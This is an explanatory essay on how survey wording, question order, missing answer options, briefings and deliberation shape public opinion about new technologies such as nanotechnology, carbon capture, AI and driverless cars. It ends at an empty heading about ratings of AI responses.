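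Much of the early work concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, which few people had heard of in the 2000s. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* summarises an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues with 1,850 people, which found that balanced information about risks and benefits did not move everyone in the same direction. According to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), people who valued individualism and hierarchy came to see more benefit than risk, compared with similar people who had read nothing, while people with egalitarian and communitarian values came to see more risk than benefit. Earlier surveys had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, but the experiment did not support many commentators' expectation that the public would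 come to like it as it learned more.

Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, concluded that the earlier link between familiarity with nanotechnology and approval of it was not causal. Individualists were more likely both to read about nanotechnology and to approve of it.

The experiment shows how average effects can mislead. If a text raises support by 10 points in one half of the public and lowers it by 10 in the other, the average effect is zero, and a split-ballot test will appear to show that the text did nothing. The experiment also suggests that people don't build opinions of new technologies solely from what the question supplies. Respondents formed their views during the survey, and the text influenced them, but values they already held determined whether it raised or lowered their support.

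In experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food, James Druckman and Toby Bolsen found in 2011 that adding facts to an argument barely made it more persuasive. People who already had a clear opinion interpreted new facts to fit it.

Early frames for AI had small effects. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a sentence about AI making people safer and improving lives, and others a sentence about dangers that could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing machines from films had no effect on their own.

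A May 2024 survey of 3,165 Americans used mock news articles of just over 400 words instead of a single sentence. All participants read a short definition of AI. One group then read an article about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, a second read one about its risks in the same areas, and a control group read nothing more. On seven-point scales, the article about benefits raised people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.40 points, and the article about risks lowered them by 0.80. The benefits article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67. Reading about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while reading about benefits had no detectable effect on it.

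The averaging model may explain why an article would change opinions more than a sentence. A respondent with five thoughts of her own moves a sixth of the way toward one added thought, but halfway toward five added thoughts that all point the same way. The stronger effect of risks is consistent with King and Slovic's study of inventions, in which messages about high risk changed ratings more often than messages about high benefit.

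Two features of the experiment may have inflated its effects. The questions came straight after the articles and covered almost exactly the same topics, so some people may have been repeating what they had read. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, a rule that did not apply to the control group. The final groups contained 829 people who had read about benefits, 877 who had read about risks and 1,330 controls. If the rule removed impatient readers from only the first two groups, the people left in them may have differed from the controls even before reading the articles.

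More recent experiments have also found framing effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told 2,142 people either that AI helps the environment or that it harms it, and varied the stated source of the claim. The message affected people's responses, but its source had hardly any effect. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two German experiments, with 862 and 868 people, in which participants either read an article about AI or talked to a chatbot. Presenting AI as a risk or as progress had modest but systematic effects on how people evaluated it.

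Hearing an argument does not always change people's opinions, even on a new issue. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov asked three groups of Americans whether they supported one. Support was 58% among those given no argument, 61% among those given an argument in favour and 60% among those given arguments on both sides. The proposed pause was in the news, so some respondents may already have heard the arguments. The word "pause" might also have given people most of the information they needed to form a view.

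Researchers who test many messages at once can easily mistake chance differences for persuasion. In three experiments with 7,867 American adults, the FrameWorks Institute compared readers of 32 short texts about AI with control groups who read nothing. One text said that AI echoes the interests of powerful people, and its readers agreed 6.5% more than the controls that biased generative AI causes harm. The difference was only 1.75% for a version that said AI echoes society's biases and didn't mention power.

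Each text had about 225 readers. Testing 32 texts on five sets of questions makes 160 comparisons. If none of the texts had any effect, about eight comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. FrameWorks Institute used that threshold, counted results that passed only a 10% threshold as marginal evidence, and presents mainly the results that support its recommendations. The power version of the echo text may well work, but it needs a separate test with new people.

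### What the respondent has just been asked

An earlier question can move a later answer closer to the earlier answer or further from it. Suppose the respondent who thinks of overworked nurses (+3) and lonely patients (−2) has just answered a question about software that spots tumours, which she values at +5. If she counts the software as another example of machines in medicine, her average for the care robot rises from +0.5 to (3 − 2 + 5)/3, or +2. Psychologists call this assimilation. If she compares the robot with the software instead, a machine that lifts patients may seem trivial beside one that finds cancer, and her rating falls, which is called a contrast effect.

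The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed that the direction of a question-order effect depends on whether people think of the first item as part of the second. A question about tumour software should therefore raise a later rating of "AI in health care", because that category includes the software, but may lower a later rating of a care robot, because the robot is a separate product.

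*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested order effects by asking respondents to judge ways of regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, with these three blocks in random order. The researchers checked whether three features of a regulation influenced answers differently in later blocks than in the first. They detected no such difference for a focus on safety. The influence of government control was 0.040 higher in the second block than in the first, and 0.029 higher in the third. The influence of international rules was higher only in the third block, by 0.028.

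If the outcome is whether people choose a proposal, as it usually is in such designs, these are shifts of 3 or 4 percentage points. They are unlikely to be due to chance, because all three results are below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, a strict threshold for six tests. The order alone doesn't show whether people came to favour government more after thinking about one use of AI, or got tired and relied on a simple rule. Randomising the order keeps either process from favouring one block over another, but the averages still mix early answers with later ones.

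Large polling organisations randomise some parts of a questionnaire's order and fix others. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center reversed the answer options for a random part of the sample and recorded who saw which order, so anyone with the data can check whether the order affected answers. It also randomised whether people first rated their confidence in the government to regulate AI or in companies to use it responsibly. But it always asked about AI's impact on society immediately before its impact on "you, personally". Someone who has just predicted harm to society may predict harm to herself to be consistent, or may feel lucky by comparison, and we can't tell which from a survey that uses only one order.

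Pew also randomly divided its respondents into two groups, but only to split up a list of chatbots. Pew asked one group whether they used Claude, Copilot or Character.ai, and the other whether they used Gemini, Meta AI or Grok. The split shortened the questionnaire but, unlike a split-ballot experiment, did not test the effect of wording.

### Choices nobody offered

Leaving out an answer option can change people's answers as much as the wording of the question can. A well-known AI example is the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars whose brakes have failed. Players saw two possible crashes and chose who should die. People in more than 200 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. The researchers reported that players tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old.

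Players could not say that a car should ignore a person's age. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published experiments that added an option to treat people equally. Most people chose that option over favouring the young or the old, or one sex over the other.

A hypothetical example shows how both results can be accurate. Suppose 80 people in 100 want cars to ignore age, 16 want them to spare the young and 4 want them to spare the old. If the 80 have to choose between young and old, and 50 of them pick the young, then 66 of the 100 will seem to want cars that spare the young. The forced choice measures which group people favor when they can't choose to ignore age. A government that read it as demand for such cars would be wrong about 50 of those 66 people.

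One reason to force the choice anyway is that a car that can only hit one person or the other will hit someone, and "treat them equally" doesn't determine whom. Some people may also choose that option to avoid an unpleasant decision, as others choose "don't know". But equal treatment is also a real policy, since engineers can build a car that doesn't try to detect age. The two questions suit different purposes, and most people have surely never considered either before. Agreement among millions of players doesn't show that they had a view on whom a car should kill before they played the game.

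### Why Ipsos and Pew disagreed in 2025

Two 2025 polls seem to give different pictures of how Americans view AI. Ipsos found that 42% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

The questions differ in several ways. Ipsos asked people for a judgement about products, while the other question was about their feelings towards a trend. A person can reasonably think that AI does more good than harm and still worry about it, as many people do about cars. Ipsos also had people agree or disagree with a favourable statement, which tends to increase agreement.

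Pew also offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". In the wording published by Pew Research Center (2023), it always came last, after the other two options in random order. The middle answer can explain only part of the gap. About 40% of the 2025 respondents chose neither side. If Pew had made them choose and they had split evenly, 70% would have been concerned and 30% excited. A tie like the one Ipsos found would have required all of them to choose "excited".

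Second Raven proposes in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that the two questions make people think of different things. In October 2025, it asked 500 American adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Most had thought only of AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, and 62% of this group agreed with the statement while 10% disagreed. The other 36% of respondents had also considered effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, and 31% of them agreed while 39% disagreed.

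The interviews came after the answers, so this striking difference doesn't show that people's thoughts shaped their answers. A woman who disagrees because she dislikes chatbots may think of unemployment only when asked to explain her answer, and mention it because it sounds like a better reason. Something else could also produce both the answer and the thought. A translator who has lost clients to AI might dislike it and readily think about its effects on employment, but she would still dislike it if the interviewer had kept her talking about her own phone. Critics of AI may also have more to say, which gives them more chances to mention society.

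The figures also don't explain the polls they were meant to explain. Second Raven found 50% agreement and 20% disagreement overall, while Ipsos had found 42% and 41% with the same statement. No mix of Second Raven's two groups gives the Ipsos result. The group that considered society split 31% to 39%, and the other group split 62% to 10%. Agreement would fall to 42% if about 65% of people considered society, but disagreement would then be only 29%. Even if everyone considered society, the result would be far from Pew's 10% to 50%. Second Raven and Ipsos may have reached different kinds of people or offered different neutral answers. The subgroups are also small, with about 180 people in the one that considered society.

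Surveys that name the object in the question give better evidence that it matters. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how risky AI was. 48.6% called it very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% said the same for the average American. A Pew Research Center report from September 2025 found people fairly open to AI for forecasting the weather or developing medicines, but opposed to it in religion and matchmaking. Someone who gives different answers to these questions may have held both opinions for years rather than made them up on the spot.

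Polls can thus disagree in the same way whether people are answering about different things or constructing their answers on the spot. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to think about either their own use of AI or its place in society, then ask everyone about the same statement. They would test one version that just says "AI" and another that describes a particular product and its consequences in detail. If what people thought about first changes their answers about "AI" but not about the product, they were mostly interpreting a vague word, as Tourangeau and Rasinski found when clear wording removed the effect of earlier questions. If it changes both by about the same amount, people are basing their evaluation on whatever they have just been thinking about.

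### The argument over the Blue Rose poll

Both explanations are relevant to a political dispute from 2026. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a report by the American polling firm Blue Rose Research, described widespread worry about AI. It reported that 69% of Americans thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and that 64% agreed with a statement that the economy is already rigged for the elite, who use new technology to "further stack the deck". The report also measured which messages about AI increased support for Democrats.

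The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours policies to promote innovation, attacked the poll in *Polling as Propaganda*. ITIF objects that the poll made people choose between helping workers, at some cost to technology companies' profits, and helping those companies, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs". ITIF says this assumes a conflict between workers and companies that economic research does not support. It also says the firm played down a much more even result, in which 44% were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, and tested an advertisement claiming AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF calls baseless.

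The firm's approach is easier to defend as campaign research. A party that wants to know which message wins votes has to show people the message, so the one-sided wording is the treatment being tested. Questions with an "even if" also have a purpose, because nearly everyone supports helping workers until it requires a trade-off. ITIF concedes that public anxiety about AI is real. Its complaint that superintelligence is "a science-fiction hypothetical" is about the technology's prospects and gives no reason to think that people misreported their fears.

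The workers question is weak because its options have such unequal drawbacks, with companies losing some profit under one and people losing their jobs under the other. A fairer version might say that helping workers would slow wage growth, or that aid to companies would likely create some jobs and eliminate others. ITIF assumes this would have changed the result, and it may be right, but the arguments about a six-month pause barely changed the answers of YouGov's respondents. Giving each version to half of a new sample would show how much of the majority for workers depends on the wording.

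## What happens to answers after people learn about or use the technology

The Dutch respondents' grades for carbon capture might have been steadier if they had known more about it or lived with it for a while. Researchers have tried to test both possibilities by giving people facts before asking their opinion and by checking whether people later do what they said they would.

### Carbon capture, with the facts supplied

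An information-choice questionnaire gives respondents expert information about the consequences of several options before asking them to choose. Three Dutch researchers, Saris, Neijens and De Ridder, developed it in the early 1980s to study preferences for ways of generating electricity. In late 2004, de Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006), in *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture*, used it with 995 people, to compare with the 327 who graded the same six technologies with hardly any information. The 995 went through these steps at home on a computer:

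1. They read about the decision: which technology should the Netherlands adopt by 2030 to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20%?
2. They learned how emissions affect the climate, and rated nine consequences of global warming and five of storing carbon dioxide underground.
3. For each technology, they read a description and 8 to 12 consequences, and rated each consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage).
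4. They looked over their own ratings and graded the technology from 1 to 10. In Dutch schools, 6 is a bare pass.
5. They picked the technology they preferred and named any that they found unacceptable.

One technology used small fuel cells to turn natural gas into electricity and heat. On average, respondents rated its lower greenhouse emissions +6.5 and its effect on acid pollution +6.1. They rated its price −3.9, after reading that households would pay about a fifth more for energy, and the disruption from new power lines and pipelines about −2.5 each. The averages for all nine consequences add up to +3.6, and the overall grade was 6.51, the highest of the six technologies.

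The table compares the informed grades with those that the 327 gave before and after reading a short, encouraging text.

| Technology (all with carbon capture) | No information | After a short text | After full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from gas in fuel cells | 6.08 | 6.38 | 6.51 |
| Hydrogen for vehicles from gas, small scale | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.46 |
| Hydrogen from gas in large plants | 6.23 | 6.50 | 6.35 |
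| Hydrogen from coal | 5.83 | 6.37 | 6.27 |
| Electricity from coal | 5.72 | 6.22 | 6.23 |
| Methane from coal beds | 5.61 | 6.45 | 5.94 |

Full information raised the average grade from 5.93 to 6.29. The short text, which described no drawbacks, raised it slightly more, to 6.36. An official who only wanted to know whether the Dutch would give carbon capture a passing grade could have got about the same answer from either.

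More surprisingly, people with no information and people with full information both ranked the three gas technologies above the three coal ones, with coal-bed methane last. Only the order among the gas technologies differed. The average uninformed grades came closer to the informed ranking than the averages after the short text did, although Daamen and colleagues had dismissed uninformed grades as worthless for prediction. Perhaps people who had never heard of these technologies already preferred gas to coal, and the full information gave them little reason to change that. With six technologies and small gaps between them, the similarity may also be partly due to chance.

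The uninformed averages leave out the people who chose "no opinion", who made up 26% to 36% of the sample depending on the technology. If those people would have been less favourable than the rest, the information had a larger effect than the table shows.

Depending on the technology, only 1.4% to 6.4% of people found it so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen concluded that informed people would probably agree to large-scale use of any of the six technologies. They also pointed out that the method measures how much the public might support a technology if it knew the facts, which may differ from present opinion.

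### The same technology next to wind and nuclear power

Everyone in the 2004 survey had to choose one form of carbon capture over another. *How the Dutch evaluate CCS options* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues, 2008) reports a second survey, run in May 2007 with 971 people, that offered a wider choice. Respondents had to choose three of seven options that would together halve Dutch emissions by 2030, and only two of the seven involved carbon capture. Before reading anything, 291 of the respondents also graded the options, so the survey can show how individuals' opinions changed.

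| Option | Grade before | Grade after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines at sea | 7.55 | 7.15 | 0.48 |
| Energy efficiency | 7.17 | 7.33 | 0.31 |
| Efficiency plus lower consumption | 6.85 | 5.84 | 0.22 |
| Fuel and electricity from plants | 6.85 | 7.41 | 0.29 |
| Nuclear power | 5.49 | 5.29 | 0.60 |
| Hydrogen from gas, with carbon capture | 5.44 | 5.92 | 0.06 |
| Electricity from coal or gas, with carbon capture | 5.13 | 5.34 | 0.28 |

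For hydrogen with carbon capture, the grade people gave before getting information barely predicted the grade they gave afterward. The information seems to have made some people keener and others more hostile, while the average grade rose by only half a point. Unreliable first answers cannot fully explain the weak link. When respondents in 2004 graded similar technologies twice in twelve minutes, their grades had correlations of about 0.35, so careless answering alone should have left some link here too. By contrast, most people had already heard of nuclear power, and the facts mostly didn't change their opinions of it.

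De Best-Waldhober and colleagues write in their summary that uninformed grades for the carbon capture options "did not predict informed evaluations at all". That is right for hydrogen but too strong for power stations, where the correlation was 0.28. Average grades were again better predictors than individual grades. Respondents rated both forms of carbon capture well below wind and ordinary efficiency, both before and after reading the information. Uninformed people's answers may therefore help a company estimate roughly how popular a new product is, but the company should not use them to predict which of those people will like it.

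People's ratings of the separate consequences accounted for about 38% of the variation in the grades they gave hydrogen after reading the information, but only about 5% of the variation in the grades they gave beforehand. De Best-Waldhober and colleagues take this as a sign of better-founded opinions, which is plausible. However, the computer had just shown each person the totals of their advantages and disadvantages, so some people may have chosen a grade to match. Asking them again a month later without the totals would show how much of the reasoning had stayed with them.

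Carbon capture got lower grades in 2007 than in 2004, when the most similar technologies scored between 6.23 and 6.51. The most likely reason is that respondents were comparing it with the alternatives, though the descriptions of the technologies had also changed somewhat and the emissions target had risen from 20% to 50%. Awareness had hardly changed. The order of the options varied, and respondents who judged a carbon capture option first, before reading about the alternatives, gave it a higher grade. The exception was hydrogen, which scored even higher when it came straight after nuclear power. So even well-informed answers depended on what people were comparing the technology with.

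The 2007 grades were probably more useful to the Dutch government, since it could build wind farms instead. But a supplier choosing between two capture methods for a plant it had already decided to build would learn more from the 2004 survey. Few respondents in 2007 felt strongly about either carbon capture option. Only 7% and 11% included them among their three choices, and 11% and 7% found them unacceptable. About a fifth of respondents chose nuclear power and another fifth rejected it, though its average grade was almost the same as for power stations with carbon capture.

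### Who decides what counts as balanced

Expert-approved information can still act as a frame, because somebody has to decide which consequences to include. The Dutch researchers took great care over that choice. People from Greenpeace and the oil company Shell helped prepare or check the text for the 2007 survey, and only 13% of respondents found it one-sided.

A change between the two surveys shows how much such decisions can matter. In 2004, the information on global warming mentioned a small chance of catastrophic changes in ocean circulation. In 2007, the researchers removed this, following a new report from the UN's climate panel, and added that warming would bring some benefits to cold regions such as Siberia. An expert panel approved both versions. The average rating of global warming rose from 2.29 to 3.09 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). This rise is more than twice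 the effect that full information had on the grades for carbon capture, which were on a longer scale. The samples were three years apart, so the edits may not explain the whole difference.

Balanced information can also turn people against a technology. Upham and Roberts (2010), in *Public Perceptions of CCS*, ran six discussion groups with 58 people in total, one each in Britain, the Netherlands, Poland, Germany, Belgium and Spain. Each group spent two hours watching a film about carbon capture in stages and discussing it. Most participants (71%) thought the information was neutral and balanced. Beforehand, many had no opinion on using the technology with coal or gas. Afterwards, the share in favour was still a little over 20%, and most of the undecided had become opposed. Opinion on nuclear power became more favourable.

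Several things could explain why these groups reacted worse than the Dutch survey respondents. Participants drew on what they already knew, and in five of the six countries someone compared stored carbon dioxide with nuclear waste. Some thought the gas could burn or explode, and the moderators, who had no special knowledge, did not correct them. Participants also compared carbon capture with renewable energy and worried that it would take money away from wind or solar power, much as the Dutch respondents liked it less once they could compare it with wind. Finally, 74% said the information was insufficient. It is reasonable to oppose an expensive technology until you know more about it, and their opposition does not show how they would have voted after a longer briefing.

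The order in which people hear information also affects their answers. Upham and Roberts describe a French survey in which 59% approved of carbon capture after a basic introduction and 38% after they had also read about the risks. In a British study that de Best-Waldhober and colleagues review, a citizens' panel became more favourable to the technology after hearing about climate change, then less favourable after a critical talk by an independent expert, so the organisers would have reported more support if the meeting had ended before that talk.

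These results make it hard to predict the effect of "more information" in general. In *Why more knowledge about CO2 storage hardly improves public attitudes*, Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and Terwel (2013) tested the common assumption that people who know more will be more favourable, and found little support for it. Briefing survey respondents can reduce guessing about what a technology is. To find out how much the answers depend on the particular briefing, researchers would have to write two briefings, have opposing experts approve both, and give each to a random half of the sample.

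### Briefing people about AI

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a similar approach for AI policy. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* reports its survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, which took about 20 minutes to complete. Respondents read what AI programs do, what benefits experts expect and what has gone wrong so far. They then considered a proposal to require AI programs to pass government-approved tests before anyone uses them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job. After judging five arguments for the proposal and five against, 79% favoured it and 20% opposed it.

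Most people found most of the arguments on both sides convincing. The first argument in favour convinced 83% and the first one against convinced 60%, so at least 43% must have been convinced by both. This fits Zaller and Feldman's view that most people hold considerations on each side of an issue. The final 79% who supported testing therefore include many who could see the case against it, which makes the figure more informative than one from a quick poll.

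The briefing was less neutral than its paired arguments suggest. Before presenting any of them, it compared testing AI with the tests that new medicines must pass. The first argument in favour repeated this comparison, and the first argument against opened with a rebuttal of it. People are probably more likely to want AI tested if they think of it as a kind of medicine than if they think of it as office software. The argument in favour also came first in every pair. The survey did not ask for opinions on the proposal before the briefing, so its results cannot show whether the briefing raised or lowered support.

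*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a balanced text. The survey covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was hopeful, gloomy or balanced, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene. In the group that read nothing, 64% said yes. The hopeful statement lowered this by 2.6 percentage points and the gloomy one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement, which set out possible gains and losses and promised to promote the technology and protect workers, raised it by 4.0.

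If the good and bad news had affected readers equally, the balanced text should have had an effect about halfway between the other two, at roughly +2 points. The estimate is too imprecise to rule this out, but it is clearly above zero. A balanced text is therefore a poor substitute for no text, and people who read one may become more worried because the bad news affects them more. The hopeful politician also promised policies, yet demand for intervention fell, so the increase probably did not happen just because a politician's promises make intervention seem normal.

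The statements mainly moved people who had started with the opposite view. Pessimists accounted for the whole drop in demand for intervention after the hopeful statement, and it was mostly optimists who became more worried about jobs after the other two. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, balanced information made people with different values disagree more. Kahan grouped people by their broad values, while Battiston and colleagues grouped them by their existing view of the technology. People already gloomy about AI also have little room to become gloomier, which would make opinions seem to converge.

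About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and there was no detectable difference between the groups. Each group had roughly 750 people, so the follow-up should have detected the original gap of about 9 points between the hopeful and gloomy groups if it had lasted, but it could easily have missed an effect of 4 points. A single short text seems to affect people's answers that day more than their views two months later.

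### A weekend of discussion

Deliberative forums give participants more than a briefing. In Deliberative Polling, a method that James Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford runs, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads vetted material, discusses proposals in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then answers the same survey again. Meta, which makes chatbots and AI glasses, has commissioned several of these forums with the laboratory.

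In the first forum on generative AI, held in October 2023, 1,545 people in four countries spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). The next had nearly 900 participants in five other countries and dealt with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). A third, on AI glasses and other wearable devices, followed in the United States in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the share of participants in each forum who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

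| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| AI agents, 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Wearables, 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

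Views improved in every country, though barely in South Africa. In the American rows, the starting figure fell by almost 12 points between 2023 and 2025, and the second group was less positive after its discussions than the first had been before its own. The two forums recruited different people and covered different products, but the comparison suggests that two years of news and experience can lower opinions by more than a weekend of discussion raises them.

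People who attend such events are unusual. For the chatbot forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. It invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 came. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and describe the results as applying to the public as a whole. But weighting cannot correct for participants being more willing than most people to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The researchers also surveyed 1,108 interested people whom they did not invite, to separate the effect of the event from that of passing time. This comparison is a good test of whether the forum changed its participants, but it does not make those participants typical.

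The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% before the chatbot forum to 71.3% afterwards, and the other countries had increases of 7 to 12 points. Some participants evidently tried the technology they were discussing, so the more positive views may partly reflect use, not only discussion. The views of users and non-users also moved closer together. Non-users had started out more cautious on questions such as whether a chatbot may be offensive.

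Learning about a technology can make people like it more in general but accept fewer versions of it. At the wearables forum, 319 Americans considered whether AI glasses should always process their surroundings and decide when to record. Participants became more positive about AI in general, but opposition to this proposal rose from 54.7% to 72.7%, while support fell slightly, from 18.2% to 16.0%. The share without an answer dropped from 13.3% to 3.9%, and the middle group also shrank. As in the European groups that discussed carbon capture, people who had been unsure mostly ended up opposed.

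Support can also rise because fewer people answer "don't know", without opinion becoming more favorable on average. Support for glasses that ask permission before recording rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, but opposition rose too, and the average rating on the forum's scale was practically the same (5.57 and 5.61).

The forum also asked about the same proposals in an imagined future, ten years on, when many people wear AI glasses. Before the discussions, support for glasses that ask permission was 5.6 points higher in this scenario than in the original question, and afterwards it was 5.5 points lower. Both gaps are small for a sample of this size, but they give no sign that deliberation made people's answers less sensitive to how the question described the setting.

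A separate forum on AI agents brought together 503 people from the United States and India in November 2025, with six companies taking part, including Microsoft and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants were happy to let agents do repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of letting them do medical or financial ones. They became more open to these riskier tasks if the agent had to get their final approval. If a survey asks only whether people would let "an AI agent" handle their money, each respondent has to guess whether the agent would need their approval.

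### Intentions and sales

Forum participants give opinions on products that most of them don't own, and they face no consequences if they are wrong. Battiston and colleagues gave their respondents a chance to act. After asking about policy, they offered three petitions about AI, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced, and later gave people a link to sign their chosen petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% of the sample did.

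A large drop from intentions to signatures was likely, because signing takes some effort and makes a person's view public. The drop also differed between petitions. Among people who had read no political statement, the optimistic petition attracted about a quarter of the intentions to sign. In the whole sample, it got 12% of the signatures, while the balanced one got 52%. A company that reduced all stated intentions by the same proportion would have predicted the wrong mix of signatures.

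Marketing researchers have studied the same gap for purchases. *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) compared many earlier studies and found that intentions were more closely related to purchases for existing products than for new ones. The relationship was also stronger for durable goods than for things people buy often, over short periods than over long ones, and for a specific brand or model than for a whole category. It was stronger, too, when people were asked about several products side by side rather than one alone. This last finding fits the Dutch results, since people shopping for energy or phones usually have alternatives, and an intention stated without considering them leaves out part of the decision.

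A correlation between intentions and purchases shows only whether higher intentions go with more purchases, across products or people. Suppose 60%, 40% and 20% of respondents say they will buy gadgets A, B and C, respectively, but only 6%, 4% and 2% do. The correlation is perfect, but a manufacturer that took the stated intentions literally would make ten times as many gadgets as it could sell. A company can learn from previous launches how much to scale down the percentages for a familiar product, but it has no comparable launches for a product unlike any other.

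In *Measuring Preferences for Really New Products* (2003), Steve Hoeffler found that people were less certain how useful a really new product would be to them than about an improved version of something familiar. He considered two ways to help people judge new products, which were having them imagine using the product and having them compare it with something they already know. Both give people more to think about, but they may also introduce assumptions. For example, someone who pictures a care robot folding her laundry may be disappointed when it only fetches medicine.

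*As Time Goes By* (Alexander, Lynch and Wang, 2008) followed people over time and found that they were less likely to carry out an intention to buy a really new product than an incrementally new one. One explanation is that people first think about what an exciting device could do for them, and only later about where to put it and how to learn to use it. If so, they meant what they said but hadn't yet considered the practical issues that would later matter to them. Failing to carry out an intention is weak evidence that someone had no preference in the first place, because buyers of new technology often have good reasons to wait, such as falling prices and early faults. Someone who puts off a purchase for a year may want the product as much as ever.

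### How asking changes what people do

Asking people what they intend to do can also change what they later do, which makes it harder to compare intentions with behaviour. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Steven Sherman, some people were asked to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity, and about 48% said they would. When the charity later called, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. The predictions were too optimistic, but making them seems to have caused many people to volunteer.

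The effect on purchases is smaller. In 1993 Vicki Morwitz and two colleagues reported, from a study of more than 40,000 households, that people who had been asked whether they intended to buy a car were more likely to buy one in the next six months. The question may remind people of a view they already hold, so that it comes to mind more easily when they shop. It may also lead them to form an intention they would not otherwise have had, which they then try to carry out. The second process seems more plausible for an unfamiliar product, because people have less of an existing view to be reminded of. But asking about a product such as a care robot can lead to purchases only if it is on sale.

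Surveying people about their intentions can make intentions appear to predict sales better than they do. Pierre Chandon, Morwitz and Werner Reinartz estimated in 2005 that the link between intentions and purchases was 58% stronger among people who had taken part in a survey than among similar people who had not. A company that surveys 1,000 people and finds that their intentions closely match their later purchases will therefore be too confident in its predictions about people it didn't survey. It can check for this by leaving a random group out of the survey and comparing their purchases with those of the people it surveyed.

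### Riding in a driverless car

Driverless cars are a useful case because people were first surveyed about them as an imagined product and can now order a ride in one by phone in several American cities. Most people had not used one when the American Automobile Association surveyed US drivers in early 2025. Only 13% of those drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it, and about six in ten were afraid to.

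Comparing people who have ridden in a driverless car with people who haven't can mislead us about whether experience changes such views, because people who trust the cars are more likely to ride in one. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 residents trust driverless cars before a taxi service opens. Of these, 60% take a ride, as do 10% of the 700 who don't trust the cars. That makes 180 trusting riders and 70 distrustful ones. If the ride changes nobody's mind, 72% of riders (180 of 250) and 16% of non-riders (120 of 750) will trust the cars, a gap of 56 percentage points that the rides did not cause.

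Asking the same people before and after their first ride removes the initial difference between riders and non-riders. But it still covers only people who chose to ride, and it cannot separate the effect of the ride from the effect of that month's news. A better test would offer free rides to a random half of the residents and later ask everyone about trust, including those who turned the offer down. Suppose the offer increases the share of people who ride by 20 percentage points and the share who trust the cars by 4. If the offer affects trust only through the rides, then among people who rode because of the offer, riding increased the share who trust the cars by about 4/20, or 20 percentage points. We would learn little about how riding affects the most fearful residents, because they would refuse even a free ride.

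Even a well-designed test would measure only what passengers can learn from riding. They find out whether the car brakes smoothly, whether it stops in awkward places and how it feels to sit behind an empty driver's seat, but they learn almost nothing about rare accidents. If a car has one serious crash per million miles, a passenger who takes fifty trips of five miles has a 0.025% chance of being in one. If the car were ten times as dangerous, the chance would be 0.25%, and nearly every passenger would still ride without a serious crash. Passengers can therefore learn from experience whether they enjoy the service long before they learn whether their trust in it is justified.

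## What ratings of AI responses reveal about the raters' preferences

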